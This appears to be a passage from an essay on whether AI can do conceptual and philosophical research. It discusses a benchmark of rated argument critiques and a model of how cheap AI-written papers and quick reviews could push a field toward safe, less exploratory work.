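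Other evidence is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results of another Epoch test that it cannot. But in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics and did useful original academic research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The gap between checkable and uncheckable work is therefore real, but it may not last.

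### Testing philosophical judgement

Epoch's tasks require judgement, but they are not philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of conceptual reasoning. It contains 951 hand-rated critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. People often disagree about whether a philosophical theory is true, but they agree more easily on whether a particular objection to it works.

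One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what she believes. A strong critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

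To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model that ranked a pair in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores. GPT-5, the best model, had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Newer and larger models usually did better. But "thinking" modes, which let a model reason for longer before answering, made little difference and sometimes worsened the results. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the improvement does not carry over to philosophy.

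If they are right, progress on checkable problems will not automatically improve AI's judgement on the rest. However, they tested models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The dataset also has weaknesses. They compared the models using Cooper's ratings as the standard, and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style of those critiques. In another benchmark, *ArgBench* (2026), judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of five skills for language models.

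Neither benchmark tests whether a model can invent a useful concept or notice what a whole field has overlooked. In 2025, the best models seemed to Carlsmith to be better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Models that good would help a researcher, but they are well short of what his plan requires.

### Cheap papers and cheap reviews

AI may change what researchers choose to study long before it can do conceptual work well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which researchers write either safe papers, designed to please reviewers, or exploratory ones. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on quick signs of quality, such as familiar presentation or an automated score. Both people and AI systems can write or review in any of these ways.

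In their illustrative version, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. A safe paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of safe papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers do the reverse. The author's average gain is therefore:

| Type of paper | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
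| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors do better by writing safe papers once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Safe papers also add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better by reviewing quickly. The field therefore settles into one of two stable states, in which either everyone writes exploratory papers and reviews carefully or everyone writes safe papers and reviews quickly. Journals accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts alone would not reveal the difference. But if a safe paper is worth 0.6 to science and an exploratory one is worth 1, the value per submission is 0.39 in the second state, 40% lower than the 0.65 in the first.

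Fast automated writing can push a field out of the better state. If an author can write two safe papers in the time one exploratory paper takes, the safe papers earn 0.70 and the exploratory paper earns 0.45, even when every reviewer is careful. In the original version, an institution could restore exploration by paying for careful reviews of more than 75% of submissions. Temporary support can also work if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed their habits that each group sustains the other's change.

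These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the conclusion. If safe papers were worth 1.2 to science, the field would be better off with them. The model may also overrate human reviewers, since Boudreau and colleagues found that experts marked down the most novel proposals. But Liu and colleagues cite evidence that automated reviewers can be worse. In one study, AI review systems accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%. Another study looked at 139 Austrian grant proposals and found that people were more likely to select those that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not.

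Liu and colleagues suggest paying people to reproduce or refute particular claims after publication. This remedy could make matters worse for conceptual work, because rewards already tend to follow what people can measure and the scheme would add to them. Liu and colleagues recognise that many conceptual contributions have no test that could settle them soon, and would leave those to expert judgement. They also want any trial of the scheme to check whether easily tested claims crowd out difficult but important questions.

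AI could also affect which questions researchers pursue by making some projects much easier. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026), an astronomer and two philosophers welcome the chance to study subjects that once took too much labour. But they warn that researchers may drift towards whatever AI makes easy without deciding that it matters more. Finding a good problem is often harder than solving it, and they think AI still often falls short at finding one.

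Automation could instead give people more reason to work on concepts. If AI will soon run experiments quickly and cheaply, some of today's experiments could wait. Carlsmith himself warned against spending time on work that slightly better systems would do far more efficiently. Researchers could spend that time on the questions AI handles worst, but they would still need employers willing to pay for a year of thinking while colleagues used AI to produce several papers a month.
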